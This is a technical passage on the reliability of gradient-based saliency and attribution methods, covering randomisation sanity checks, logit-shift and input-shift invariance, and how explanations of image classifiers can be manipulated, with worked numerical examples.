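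Shah and colleagues report in their review of this work that the plain gradient passed, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at each ReLU) hardly changed. The multiplication in gradient times input and integrated gradients explains much of their result. It gives the black background of a handwritten digit a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit remains visible even if the gradient is pure noise.

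The same effect is measurable in images without black pixels. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gradients before and after randomisation are independent noise from a normal distribution. The size of each score is |xᵢ| · |gᵢ|, and its logarithm is the sum of log |xᵢ| and log |gᵢ|. The two maps share only the first term, so their log sizes have a correlation of

variance of log |x| / (variance of log |x| + variance of log |g|) = 1 / (1 + 1.23) = 0.45

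The signed scores, in contrast, have a correlation of 0, because half of the gradients change sign at random. Gradient times input can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the researchers compare signed scores or their sizes. This may be why *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a rank correlation close to zero for integrated gradients as soon as the last layer is random. In that study, DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

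It is also unclear whether an attribution should change completely when the weights are randomized. For the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the exact contributions are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. If x₂ is 0, its contribution is 0 for any weights, so a method that reports 0 is correct. The visible outline can mislead people who judge maps by eye, because it makes a random network's map look sensible, but it is not in itself an error in the scores.

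*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. Its experiments use pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

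Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model, finds that rank correlations are low and ordinary correlations somewhat higher, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting numbers would also pass. The test can detect attributions that don't depend on the model, but passing it doesn't show that an attribution is accurate.

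### Different gradients for the same predictions

A classifier's predictions do not even determine its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret made this point in 2021 in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Take any function h(x) and add it to every logit:

new zₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + h(x)

The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so the common factor e^h(x) cancels and every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of h.

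Suppose a classifier has two logits, 2a and 0, and someone adds 10b to both. At a = b = 1, gradient times input for the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10). Feature b now appears five times as important as a, though it has no influence on any probability. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives exactly the same scores. Every complete method has this problem when it explains a single logit, because its scores must add up to the change in that logit, which now includes the change in the added term.

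Training doesn't remove h, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Nor does it remove the arbitrary part of one-hot gradients. Explaining the difference between two logits again solves the problem, because h cancels.

The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient doesn't contain h either. Shah and colleagues repeated their DiffROAR tests with the gradient of the loss, and ordinary ResNets again scored below zero when k was under 30%. An arbitrary shift in the logits therefore can't explain why gradients failed in those tests.

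### Shifted inputs

Kindermans and colleagues proposed a similar test for inputs in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Start with a network whose first layer computes Wx + b. Build a second network that receives x + m, where m is a fixed shift, and lower its biases by Wm:

W(x + m) + (b − Wm) = Wx + b

The two networks do the same calculation from the first layer on. Their gradients are also identical, so saliency passes the test. Gradient times input changes from xᵢgᵢ to (xᵢ + mᵢ)gᵢ.

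For a white digit on a black background, a shift of −1 changes white from 1 to 0 and black from 0 to −1. Gradient times input then gives the digit's pixels a score of 0 and attributes the output entirely to the background. The shift m can also be a different picture, and traces of that picture then appear in the map.

Integrated gradients fail in the same way if the user keeps the baseline at zero, which now represents a white image. If the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to −1, the difference between input and baseline stays the same and so do the scores. Expected gradients pass the test without any adjustment, because their baselines come from the shifted data. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so its users have to decide what zero should represent before they train the network.

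### Deliberate manipulation

The misleading explanations so far arise by accident, but someone could also produce one on purpose. According to Shah and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that explanations can be pushed towards arbitrary targets, and traced this to the geometry of neural networks. Shah and colleagues also cite Ghorbani and colleagues, who changed explanations by making imperceptible changes to the input, and Heo and colleagues, who changed them by altering the model.

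Curvature makes such attacks possible. If δ is a small change to the input, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, then

change in output ≈ g · δ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

An attacker looks for a δ that keeps the first quantity small and makes the second large. In a strongly curved network, a tiny δ is enough.

Averaging along a path offers only partial protection. The function

f(a, b) = a + b + 0.01 · sin(1000(a − b))

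never differs from a + b by more than 0.01. Raising a from 1 to 1.00314 has these effects:

| | At (1, 1) | At (1.00314, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.000 | 2.003 |
| Gradient times input | (11, −9) | (−9.03, 11) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (11, −9) | (1.008, 0.995) |

Completeness keeps the sum of the integrated gradients close to 2, but the ripple can still distort how that sum is divided between a and b. At (1, 1), the whole path runs along the line a = b, where the ripple is steepest, so averaging the gradients doesn't cancel its effect.

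Altering the model can be just as effective a test. Suppose every photograph in a dataset has a white pixel in one corner, with the value u = 1. Adding 100 · (u − 1) to a logit doesn't change the model's output on any of these photographs. But saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline all add 100 to the corner pixel's score. Path methods that use real photographs from the same dataset as baselines don't add this score, because u equals 1 along the whole path.

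Smoothing limits how much an attack on the input can change the gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds L and SmoothGrad's noise has standard deviation s, a change δ to the input can move the smoothed gradient by at most about 0.8 · L · ‖δ‖ / s, so doubling the noise halves the limit. Adversarial training also makes gradients more stable, according to work that Shah and colleagues cite. They warn against treating stability as accuracy, since a map that is identical for every input is perfectly stable, and an accurate explanation of an unstable network must also be unstable.
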